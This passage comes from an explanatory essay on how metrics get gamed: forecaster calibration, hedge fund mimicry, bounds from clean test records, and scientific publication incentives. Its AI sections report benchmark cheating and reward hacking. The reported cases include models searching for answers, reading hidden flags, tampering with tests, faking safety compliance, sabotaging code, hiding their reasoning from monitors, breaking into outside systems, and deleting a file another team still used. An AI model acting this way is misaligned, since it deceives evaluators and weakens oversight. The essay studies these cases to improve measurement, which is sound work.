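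Charlatans are easier to screen out if experts can gather evidence. Suppose a drug trial has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct figure three times out of four. Under the contract, the applicant receives £350, names the less likely outcome, and pays £800 if that outcome happens. A charlatan who thinks success and failure are equally likely has a 50% risk of paying the penalty and expects to lose £50. An expert who starts with the same opinion can run the pilot, which cuts the risk to 37.5%, and expects to gain £50 before paying for the study. If the study costs less than £50, the expert accepts the contract and the charlatan refuses it.

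A charlatan who is sure that the correct figure is 75% would still accept the contract, because he would name failure as the less likely outcome and expect only a 25% risk of paying the penalty. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract bad enough to deter every charlatan, whatever he believes, would also deter every expert.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

An ignorant forecaster is much easier to expose when a real expert is forecasting the same events. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose grouping days by what both forecasters said. If one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rain on days when the other gives 30%, at least one of them must fail, because it can't have rained on both 40% and 30% of those days.

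In the town where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain passes when the examiner tests her alone. She fails when the examiner tests her alongside a rival who forecasts every day correctly, because it rains on all the days when he says 100% and she says 50%, not on half of them.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a real expert will pass this test whatever the other forecasters do. Whatever strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, she has no chance of passing when tested alongside an expert, except in a topologically small set of climates. As with the test of whole theories, this doesn't mean that those climates are unlikely.

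The method depends on having an expert to compare with. If both forecasters are ignorant, a stricter version of the test will usually fail at least one of them, but a forecaster who passes may still know nothing. The stricter test also fails some real experts. Comparisons also need a lot of data. If two forecasters each sort their forecasts into ten bands, there are 100 combinations, and collecting 100 days of data for each would take at least 27 years.

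### Calibration scores that reward honesty

Forecasters who know the true probabilities may also score better on calibration tests by hiding what they know. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with weather in blocks of three days. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. It will rain on about half of her 50% days, but chance will usually leave a small gap between her forecast and the actual frequency.

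A less honest forecaster can reduce her calibration error to zero. If the first day is wet, she says 50% again for the second day, although she knows it will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50% again for the third day, although she knows it will be wet. Either way, it rains on exactly half of the days for which she says 50%, but her readers would have been better off with the honest forecasts.

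Haghtalab and colleagues suggest scoring a random selection of days, where each day has an even chance of being included, and averaging the score over all possible selections. The forecaster can no longer rely on an error on one day to cancel an error on another, because the selection may include only one of them. On this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest any forecaster could achieve.

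Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found that on every earlier calibration measure a forecaster never does worse by replacing all her forecasts with their average. They devised a measure on which she does best by forecasting honestly, if she gives all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, the examiner divides the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each group, the examiner subtracts the number of wet days from the sum of the forecasts and squares the result. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by *T*², averaged over all cut-offs.

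If the outcomes are independent, the forecaster's expected error has two parts. The first is the error her forecasts would have if the examiner could compare them with the true probabilities instead of the weather. This part is zero when she is honest. The second comes from the randomness of the weather, and she can't affect it.

This removes a reason to lie, but calibration still doesn't test knowledge. Suppose each day has either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain, with equal probability. Over 100 days, an expert who reports those chances has an expected error of 0.0016, and someone who always says 50% has an expected error of 0.0025. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of days grows, because both forecasters are calibrated.

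Honesty and usefulness can also conflict. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) consider measures that limit how much people can lose by acting on a forecaster's numbers instead of the base rate. They prove that no such measure can both reward honesty and give suitably low errors to accurate forecasts in every case. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random, because forecasters can then no longer exploit the exact points where people change their decisions.

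### Copying a fund manager's returns

Investors face a similar problem with hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their strategies secret. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* how a manager with no skill can copy a brilliant manager's returns without knowing the strategy behind them.

Suppose the manager has $100 million and wants to report a return 10% better than government bonds. He puts the money in bonds and sells a bet on some unlikely event, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day. If the event happens, the fund must pay out everything it then holds, which wipes it out. He chooses an event for which such a bet costs one-eleventh of the payout, so he receives $10 million for promising to pay $110 million. The fund now holds $110 million. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps all of it and he reports an excellent year.

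At a fair price, the event has a chance of one in eleven, so the fund survives the year with probability 10/11, or 1/1.1. Foster and Young show that the manager can arrange for a chance of survival at least this high. The same trick works for any target. To multiply the fund by *x* relative to bonds in one year, he accepts a risk of at most 1 − 1/*x* of losing everything. He can therefore show any sequence of excess returns he likes with probability at least

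1/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is the factor for one year. For 10% a year over ten years, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%. A more modest record is easier to fake, and he could beat bonds by 2% a year for ten years with a probability of about 82%.

The manager's investors run the same risk whether or not he is a fraud. Foster and Young point out that he may sincerely believe he can outsmart the market and not realise that he has been lucky so far.

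The record is still some evidence of skill. At fair prices, an unskilled manager has at most a 39% chance of beating bonds by 10% every year for ten years, because his fund can't grow faster than bonds on average. Suppose one manager in ten really can beat bonds by that much every year, and the other nine are mimics aiming for the same record. An investor who sees ten such years should raise the probability that the manager is skilled from 10% to about 22%, a much smaller increase than most people would expect.

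### Why better fee contracts don't help

Hedge fund managers often receive 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any excess return. In Foster and Young's example, the fund holds $100 million and bonds pay 5%. A skilled manager who beats bonds by 10% a year earns over $80 million in ten years, while a mimic with no skill can expect over $40 million. Foster and Young find that none of the usual proposals for fixing this keeps out mimics.

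One proposal is to pay the bonus only when the fund is above its previous peak, but the mimic's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Another is to hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years. The fund has a 61% chance of collapsing before then, but if it survives, the bonus is about $43 million, so the mimic can still expect about $17 million on top of the annual fees. (Foster and Young's paper gives $43 million as the expected bonus, but that leaves out the chance of collapse.) Requiring the manager to invest his own money in the fund doesn't deter him much either, since on average his stake does as well as it would in bonds.

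Penalties can't deter the mimic without also deterring the skilled manager. Suppose, ignoring the interest on bonds for simplicity, that every manager has to deposit $10 million and loses it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could turn that $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it himself, so he will take the job only for fees of more than $15.9 million. With fees of $15.9 million, the mimic has a 39% chance of earning them and a 61% chance of losing $10 million, so he almost exactly breaks even, and any higher fees would attract him too.

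This argument assumes mimics care only about their average earnings. Many people would not take a 61% risk of losing $10 million for a small average gain, so penalties may deter more mimics in practice than in the model. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic could spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets.

They conclude that a record of returns can't by itself separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and that skilled managers should reveal more about their strategies and risks. An investor who could see the mimic's positions would find the promise to pay $110 million on the day the mimic made it, perhaps years before the fund collapsed. The positions show what would happen to the fund in markets that haven't occurred yet. This is one reason to judge methods by how they work as well as by their results.

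### Long runs without a failure

Many methods resemble the mimic's fund in that they nearly always work but occasionally fail at great cost. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record can establish about them. If a method fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

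If the failure rate were higher than about 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/*n* an approximate 95% upper bound. Any lower rate remains compatible with the record. The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Ten years is too short for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the yearly chance of collapse. The mimic's fund has a 9% chance of collapsing each year, so its ten good years are not surprising. An investor would have to see 32 good years in a row before a 9% yearly risk became hard to believe.

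The same arithmetic applies to safety testing. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its customers' servers and mainly fears that the agent will delete live data. The agent completes 1,000 test jobs without deleting any, so the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the agent will do 10,000 jobs a day, the test can't rule out 30 deletions a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million jobs without a deletion, or about 4.7 million if the agent deleted data once during the test.

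A clean record is even weaker evidence if somebody has selected it, like the best score among 27 equally good systems. If 60 suppliers each offer an agent that deletes data in 0.3% of jobs, about three of the agents will, by luck, get through 1,000 jobs without deleting any.

The bound also assumes that the test jobs are a random sample of the jobs the agent will do. The agent might delete data only when a disk is full, and none of the test servers had a full disk. Running another million jobs on those servers would lower the calculated bound to about three in a million, but it wouldn't show what the agent does when a disk fills up. A hundred jobs on full disks would be far more useful. They would probably expose the fault if it were common, and if the agent deleted nothing, the company could put an upper bound of about 3% on the deletion rate in that situation.

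## AI systems that score without doing the task

An AI agent that gets through 1,000 server jobs without deleting any data may not have done the jobs. If the tester's program only checks that the log ends with "backup complete", the agent can pass by writing those words. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. They call it *contamination* when the test answers were in the system's training data, which can give it an unearned score even if it does nothing unusual during the test.

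### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it soon became a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A system receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed. Its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote for the original fix.

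OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed.

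The 59.4% rate comes from the hard problems, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a system working only from the descriptions could expect to score about 84% at most, even if every other problem was sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some of the problems. This is unsurprising, since the fixes are public and developers train their systems on public code.

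The two faults made each other worse. Almost any programmer who works from the description will fail a test that requires a name the description doesn't mention, but a system that remembers the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning named the software version that had introduced it. Remembering this broke no rule, but the model's score no longer measured how well it could fix an unfamiliar bug.

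OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best systems' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others are so loose that incomplete solutions pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 percentage points from broken ones.

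### Finding the answers and tampering with the tests

An agent that can use the internet and run programs may also find the answers during the test. In Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, an agent has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Many of the exercises have solutions published online. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read the flag from the testing system's files.

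Earlier audits found much less cheating on Cybench than *Every Model Cheats* did. One found it in 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1%. Part of the difference is that *Every Model Cheats* covers more models and counts a run as cheating if the agent searched for the exercise by name, whether or not it downloaded a solution. Some of those agents may have found nothing useful and then solved the exercise themselves, so 26.1% could understate how well the agents do without cheating.

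Agents can also interfere with the scoring. Researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by tampering with the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring kinds of benchmark flaw and introduces BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for these flaws.

### How training can teach cheating

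Developers train many AI systems by having them attempt tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. An attempt that passes the check without doing the task earns the same reward as one that does the task.

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at a hard task. One solves it properly, four exploit a weak test, and the rest fail. Training that rewards passing the test would reinforce four shortcuts and one proper solution. On an easy task with 80 proper solutions and four shortcuts, it would mostly reinforce proper work. Systems should therefore learn to cheat mainly on tasks they can rarely do honestly, which are the tasks evaluators use to find the limits of a system's ability.

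*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with checkable rewards, took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the related model DeepSeek-V3. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so checkable rewards may not explain the whole gap. Such training does not make cheating inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut in the same test.

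A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake compliance with safety rules and sabotaged code that the researchers had asked it to write for the study. Telling the model during training not to cheat made this other misbehaviour worse, while telling it that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. Anthropic's theory is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

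### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is best known for measuring their *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model not yet on general release. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

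METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
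|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different time horizons. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20% and its time horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the time horizon is longer than a day. If the tester drops the six runs with cheating, the rate is two out of four, or 50%, and the time horizon is one day.

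Dropping the runs can make the model look better than it is. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones it found easier, just as the rain forecaster's record improves when she skips the doubtful days. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

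METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for a customer who asked for a working program and did not get one. But 11.3 hours may underestimate what the model could do if it worked honestly, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have managed the proper solution. The 270-hour figure is the least believable of the three as a measure of programming skill, because it counts work the model did not do and extrapolates far beyond the longest tasks in the set.

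METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said this review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

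### The AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI ran five models 475 times each and used another AI model to look for actions that went outside the task or broke its rules. The study found that every model attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

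AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. The figures also include failed attempts, so they do not show how much the cheating would have raised the scores. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the affected tasks and found far more cheating, because many of the attempts had not worked.

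AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Five models from two developers are a small sample for ruling out a trend, but they are enough to show that the ranking depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had seen, but in AISI's test it did about as well as GPT-5.4, allowing for chance, which could move each figure by a point or two.

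When asked about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning helped only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. Thaman had found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so written reasoning can be useful evidence of cheating, but its absence does little to show that a model did not cheat.

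In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The same month, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). According to The Decoder, the models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark.

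Before AISI publishes any capability result, its staff read the transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated it. To the best of their knowledge, the published figures include no successful cheating. This review makes the figures much more reliable than raw scores, but it catches only the cheating that reviewers can recognise, and AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

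### Two benchmarks for cheating

Several organisations now publish cheating rates. Like any other metric, a cheating rate depends on which cases the organisation counts.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, built the benchmark *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) to test whether AI systems cheat when given the chance. In each task, the researchers make it clear that they expect honest work, plant a clue that leads to a shortcut, and define in advance what counts as taking it. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file points to another file containing the answer. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read the answer counts as cheating. The overall score is the average of ten categories, including mathematics, writing and board games. One category instead measures how far a model shifts its probability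 estimates towards what the user believes or would like to be true.

Some of these tasks are impossible to pass honestly. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a false number planted in the files, so an agent that counts correctly fails repeatedly. Such tasks are a good test of what an agent does under pressure, but they do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. According to Transformer, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' coding tasks.

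In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its own benchmark, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Many people would call that reckless rather than dishonest, and CheatBench has no equivalent.

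Four models have results on both benchmarks:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49% (nine categories) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The models rank in roughly the same order on both benchmarks, although Gemini and Grok swap places. Every cheating rate is lower on Gray Swan's benchmark. An average rate can also hide large differences between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of CheatBench's categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs, which account for more than half of its overall score.

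### What a lower rate shows

GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 47% on CheatBench, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The wording of a test can make about as much difference, so these results don't establish a 46-point fall. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

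Comparing two models on the same test is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about a quarter as often as Claude Opus 5 on CheatBench and less than a third as often on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two organisations wrote different tasks and counted different things but found similar drops, so Claude Opus 5.5 probably cheats less in situations like these. Only Gray Swan's result is available for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is good news but much weaker evidence of improvement.

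Neither comparison shows how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It added that far less visible misbehaviour in later models could be more concerning, since they might have learned to evade detection. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's makers, makes a similar point in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, saying that a model may learn to avoid monitors if they can make it lose reward during training. A very low cheating rate therefore shows that a model doesn't cheat openly in these tests, but a model that hides its cheating well would get the same result as an honest one.

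A model's comments about being tested don't settle how aware it was of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which could mean that it was less aware or that it kept quiet. On CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3% of the others. Suspicion evidently doesn't stop them from cheating, but the comparison doesn't measure suspicions they never voiced.

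Some tests make cheating visible in the results, so nobody has to judge the agent's motives or trust its reasoning. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents build prediction models from data containing a planted shortcut, which works on the public data but not on data the testers hold back. A large gap between an agent's scores on the two datasets shows that it used the shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) also plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, because human and AI judges can both be unreliable. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that adding held-out tests helped little. Planted shortcuts are probably most useful in unclear cases, but they can only catch agents that use them.

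An agent may also switch to a kind of cheating the testers did not anticipate. When Kouremetis gave models a strict list of prohibited behaviour, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Another useful check is to run the model in different software. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of CheatBench runs in its developer's own software, and in 96.6% when Phan and colleagues connected it to a general-purpose alternative. A model that is honest only in familiar software has learned something much narrower than honesty. New tasks would provide a similar check. The Center for AI Safety has released CheatBench publicly, so developers could train on it, and a future model might score well because it recognises the photograph and the jigsaw. Gray Swan keeps its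 tasks private for this reason. Doing well on the public tasks but badly on fresh private ones would be strong evidence that a model had learned the test.

The best evidence would come from ordinary use and from the developers' own records. If cheating fell in real work as well as in tests, better hiding would be a less likely explanation, especially if people had checked the finished work instead of relying on an automated monitor. Outsiders would also need to know whether the developer had penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, since this can teach it to hide such reasoning. OpenAI avoided doing this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR counted that in the company's favour. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

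## Publication and replication as targets in science

Training can teach an AI system to cheat because it reinforces whatever earned a reward. Hiring can have a similar effect on a scientific field. If universities hire the researchers with the most publications, and those researchers train the next generation, methods that yield many publications will spread. This can happen even if every scientist is honest and nobody picks a method in order to publish more.

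### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated this process with 100 honest laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding errors. In each round, a laboratory with effort *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100, starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀*e*, so careful laboratories start fewer. One hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory recognises a true hypothesis with probability *W*, which Smaldino and McElreath call its power, and mistakes a false one for true with probability

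α = *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

At the end of the round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one that has earned the most credit for its publications founds a replacement, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes. This inheritance represents students who work as their supervisors taught them and researchers who copy successful colleagues.

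With power fixed at 80%, the formulas give these results for 1,000 rounds:

| Effort | Studies started | Findings published | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 78 | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 765 | 199 | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 680 | 80 | 600 |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, but they are of little use because readers can't tell them from the 600 false ones.

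All the laboratories started with an effort of 75. No laboratory changed its own methods, but careless ones had more successors, so over a million rounds effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication would prevent this, under assumptions that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained. The laboratories came to devote about 8% of their studies to replication, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, the decline slowed but did not stop.

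A simpler simulation, with equal numbers of careful and careless laboratories and no inheritance, showed why. With enough replication, the careful laboratories earned more on average, but some careless ones were never caught, and the luckiest of them earned more than any other laboratory. The most successful laboratories train the most successors, so coming top matters more than the average result, as in a forecasting contest with a single prize. A penalty can therefore make careless laboratories do worse on average and still leave carelessness as the best way to come top.

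The evidence from real science is less clear. Statistical power usually means the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Studies with low power are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them and publish the ones that come out positive. The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to the problem of low power in 1962. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement over the period.

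This is good evidence that telling scientists to do better had little effect. It is weaker evidence for the model, which predicts that methods will get worse, whereas statistical power stayed about the same. Smaldino and McElreath accept that their data are inconclusive and that careers rarely depend on publication counts alone. The pressure to publish has grown in at least one place, though. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

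### When careful methods survive

In the first model, laboratories pick hypotheses blindly, so effort only helps them avoid false positives, which journals would have published anyway. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort also improve the choice of what to test. A laboratory that studies earlier work and develops a theory is more likely to pick a true hypothesis. The probability is

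(*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1))/*e*

which rises from *b*₀ at the lowest effort towards *b*₁ at the highest. In their main example, it rises from 1% towards 25%. Effort then increased over time instead of collapsing, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed.

Effort collapsed again when every laboratory was given the better hypotheses without having to work for them, because being careful no longer benefited a laboratory. When good hypotheses take work, a laboratory that becomes slightly less careful tests worse ideas. Its tests are still strict, so more of its results are negative and it publishes less.

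However, careless science was also a stable outcome. In the main example, at most 25% of a careful laboratory's hypotheses are true, and its tests wrongly support at least 4% of the false ones. It can therefore get a positive result in at most 28% of its studies (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04), while a laboratory that declares every hypothesis true gets one in every study. Careful laboratories survive because methods change only by small steps in this model, and a small reduction in effort leads to fewer publications. A laboratory that could abandon nearly all its standards at once, without reviewers noticing, would publish far more.

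The two models therefore disagree mainly about whether careful work helps laboratories publish more. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, it does when theory separates good hypotheses from bad ones and the available methods can keep the false positive rate low, to about 8% or less in one version. Replication alone was still not enough to produce careful science in their model. Combined with theory, it could shift a field from the careless outcome to the careful one, but it worked best as a fixed policy, because laboratories that could choose how much to replicate did very little.

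Nobody has measured how much theory improves the choice of hypotheses in a real field, so we can't use the models to tell which fields are in danger. A field with precise theories is probably safer than one in which researchers test whatever seems interesting. Both models assume that negative results about new hypotheses go unpublished. This is roughly true of many journals, but editors can change it, for instance by accepting studies before anyone knows the results.

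### Papers, citations and public health data

Publication counts have become less informative for reasons other than false findings. In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin analysed more than 120 million papers and found that papers had become shorter and more numerous, with more authors on each. A long publication list therefore represents less work per author than it used to. Reference lists had also grown and authors often cited themselves, both of which inflate citation counts.

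Fire and Guestrin see these trends as Goodhart's law in action. It surely explains some of the change, but some questions also need hundreds of people, which makes author lists longer, and online journals have made publishing cheaper. We can't tell from the trends alone how much each cause contributed.

Direct evidence shows that people can manipulate citation measures. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment in which researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own real work extensively in them, and put them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indices rose dramatically.

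More recently, researchers have produced large numbers of near-identical papers from publicly available health data. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, studied papers based on NHANES, an American government survey of health and nutrition. They found 341 that linked a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single illness. There were about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024.

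Such a dataset offers a huge number of possible papers. With 100 factors and 50 illnesses, there are 5,000 pairs to test, and about 250 of them would look statistically significant by chance even if no factor were related to any illness. This is p-hacking across a whole field. Each paper may report its one analysis accurately, but nobody counts the pairs that other people tried. Suchak and colleagues checked 28 of the papers' findings about depression, and only 13 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

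They were concerned about AI tools and about paper mills, companies that sell authorship of manufactured papers. AI is well suited to this work, since a program can download the data, test the pairs and draft the text. AI probably helped the later growth in the number of papers, but it can't have started it, because the number had already risen eightfold in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

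### What a replication rate measures

A replication rate seems harder to inflate than a publication count, because it depends on what other people find. In the simplest case, a share *s* of a field's claims are true, replications detect true effects with probability *p*, and false claims pass by luck 2.5% of the time. The replication rate is then

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × 0.025

If 60% of claims are true and replications detect 80% of true effects, the replication rate is 49%, so a rate of about half doesn't mean that half the claims are false.

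The largest recent estimate is also 49%. It comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports their attempts to replicate studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these papers, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. About 40% showed no significant effect, and almost 10% showed a significant effect that conflicted with the original.

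Most of the replications had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples can't explain the failures. But the true effects may have been smaller than reported. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Correlations should shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results, for the same reason that the top applicant's score drops in her second year.

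The SCORE researchers also applied 12 other definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The definitions can conflict. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10. The replication is statistically significant, so it succeeds by the usual standard. It also falls within the original study's margin of error, about 0.06 to 0.42. But the replication's own margin of error, about 0.04 to 0.16, excludes the original 0.25, so it fails by that standard.

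The lowest of the 13 rates came from this last standard, which is strict when replications are large. The highest came from pooling the original result with the new one, which is lenient because the original was positive. Rates vary similarly in biomedical research. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated laboratory experiments from Brazilian papers, reported rates between 15% and 45% in 2025, depending on the criterion.

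### Raising the rate without learning more

SCORE's researchers had no reason to prefer a high rate or a low one, but a university or field that won funding for a high rate would have a reason to raise it. Its members could do so in several ways without improving their methods.

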